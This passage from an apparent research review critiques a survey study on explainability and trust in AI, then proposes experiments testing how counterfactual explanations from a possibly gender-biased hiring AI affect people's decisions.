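*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) used only questionnaires, in which 342 participants in South Korea each rated an AI system of their choice. Those who found the system's explanations clearer also reported understanding it better, trusting it more, being better at judging when to trust it, and relying on it more. All the indirect effects Rehman tested were significant.

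As Rehman says, the study can't show that any of these caused the next, because someone who likes a product may rate it highly on every question. Participants also judged the calibration of their own trust, and nobody observed their decisions. Even taken at face value, the whole chain is weak. Multiplying its four coefficients (0.349 × 0.388 × 0.631 × 0.600) gives 0.05, so a one standard deviation difference in perceived explainability would go with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in reported reliance.

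### Experiments that would separate the accounts

To find out whether a mental state matters, an experimenter has to change it directly. The hiring task is a good place to start because its reported reversal is the hardest result to explain. All 14 mixed pairs in each phase would need to have equal total scores, so that each person contributes 14 useful choices per phase instead of about 1.6. If people choose between tied candidates roughly at random, this change would cut the number of usable participants needed for the same precision to about a ninth.

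One group should receive counterfactuals from an unbiased AI. None of the psychological accounts predicts a shift towards either gender in this group, because the losing candidates would include equal numbers of men and women. A useful variation would have the AI recommend men and women equally often but give counterfactuals only when a woman lost. If people then came to favour women, sympathy for the loser would be a much better explanation than reactance against a bias.

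Another group would read counterfactuals about the winning candidate, for example that the AI would not have recommended her if her soft skills score had been lower. The information is nearly the same, but participants would focus on the winner, so sympathy for the loser should disappear. Participants might even move towards the gender the AI favours. Careful checking should depend much less on which candidate the counterfactual describes.

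Another group would read equally long sentences with no useful information, such as "I compared the scores of both candidates before making this recommendation." If their decisions changed as much as those of people given counterfactuals, the content of the explanations would not have mattered. Comparing counterfactuals with causal explanations in a separate group would show whether mentioning an alternative has any added effect.

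Experimenters can easily vary time and pressure. Some participants could wait 30 seconds before choosing, with no explanation to read, while others read counterfactuals under a deadline. If counterfactuals work by making people think, the pause should reproduce their effect and the deadline should weaken it. To vary pressure, the AI could say "you might consider A" to one group and "you must choose A" to another. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) similarly compared how much reactance direct and polite chatbot feedback caused. Experimenters could use a three-question reactance scale, like the one in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), to check that the stronger wording felt more coercive.

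To test whether counterfactuals change decisions by lowering trust, experimenters could tell some participants that the AI had performed very well in earlier tests and others that it had performed poorly, while giving both groups the same recommendations and explanations. If counterfactuals work only by lowering trust, strongly reassuring participants about the AI's accuracy should cancel the effect.

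Finally, participants could return after a day and again after a week to make more choices without the AI. Irritation and sympathy would probably have faded by then, but a new belief about what makes a good employee could last. The table shows what each account predicts, including the result that would best support it.

| Account | While people use the AI | After a biased AI is gone | Most telling result |
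|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checking | Higher $d'$ where checking is possible | Less bias uptake, no reversal | A pause has the same effect and a deadline weakens it |
| Lower trust | Higher $c$, same $d'$ | Less bias uptake, no reversal | Reassurance about accuracy cancels the effect |
| Reactance | Higher $c$, especially with forceful advice | Bias reversal that soon fades | Gentle wording removes the reversal |
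| Sympathy for the loser | More choices of the losing option | Bias reversal | Counterfactuals about the winner remove the reversal |
| Changed beliefs about features | More weight on the features named | Less bias uptake, no reversal | The new weights last for a week |
| Contrast with own reasoning | Higher $d'$ where the person first disagreed | Better unaided decisions if the explanations were true | No benefit where the person already agreed |
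| Chance or design | No consistent pattern | No effect in a large replication, or the same effect without counterfactuals | Uninformative text has the same effect |

Several accounts could be true at once. For example, someone might check more carefully because she trusts the AI less, so an experiment that changes only trust or only checking might find a partial effect. An experiment that varied both time and the AI's stated accuracy, with a separate group for each combination, would show whether a pause still helps people who have little reason to doubt the AI.
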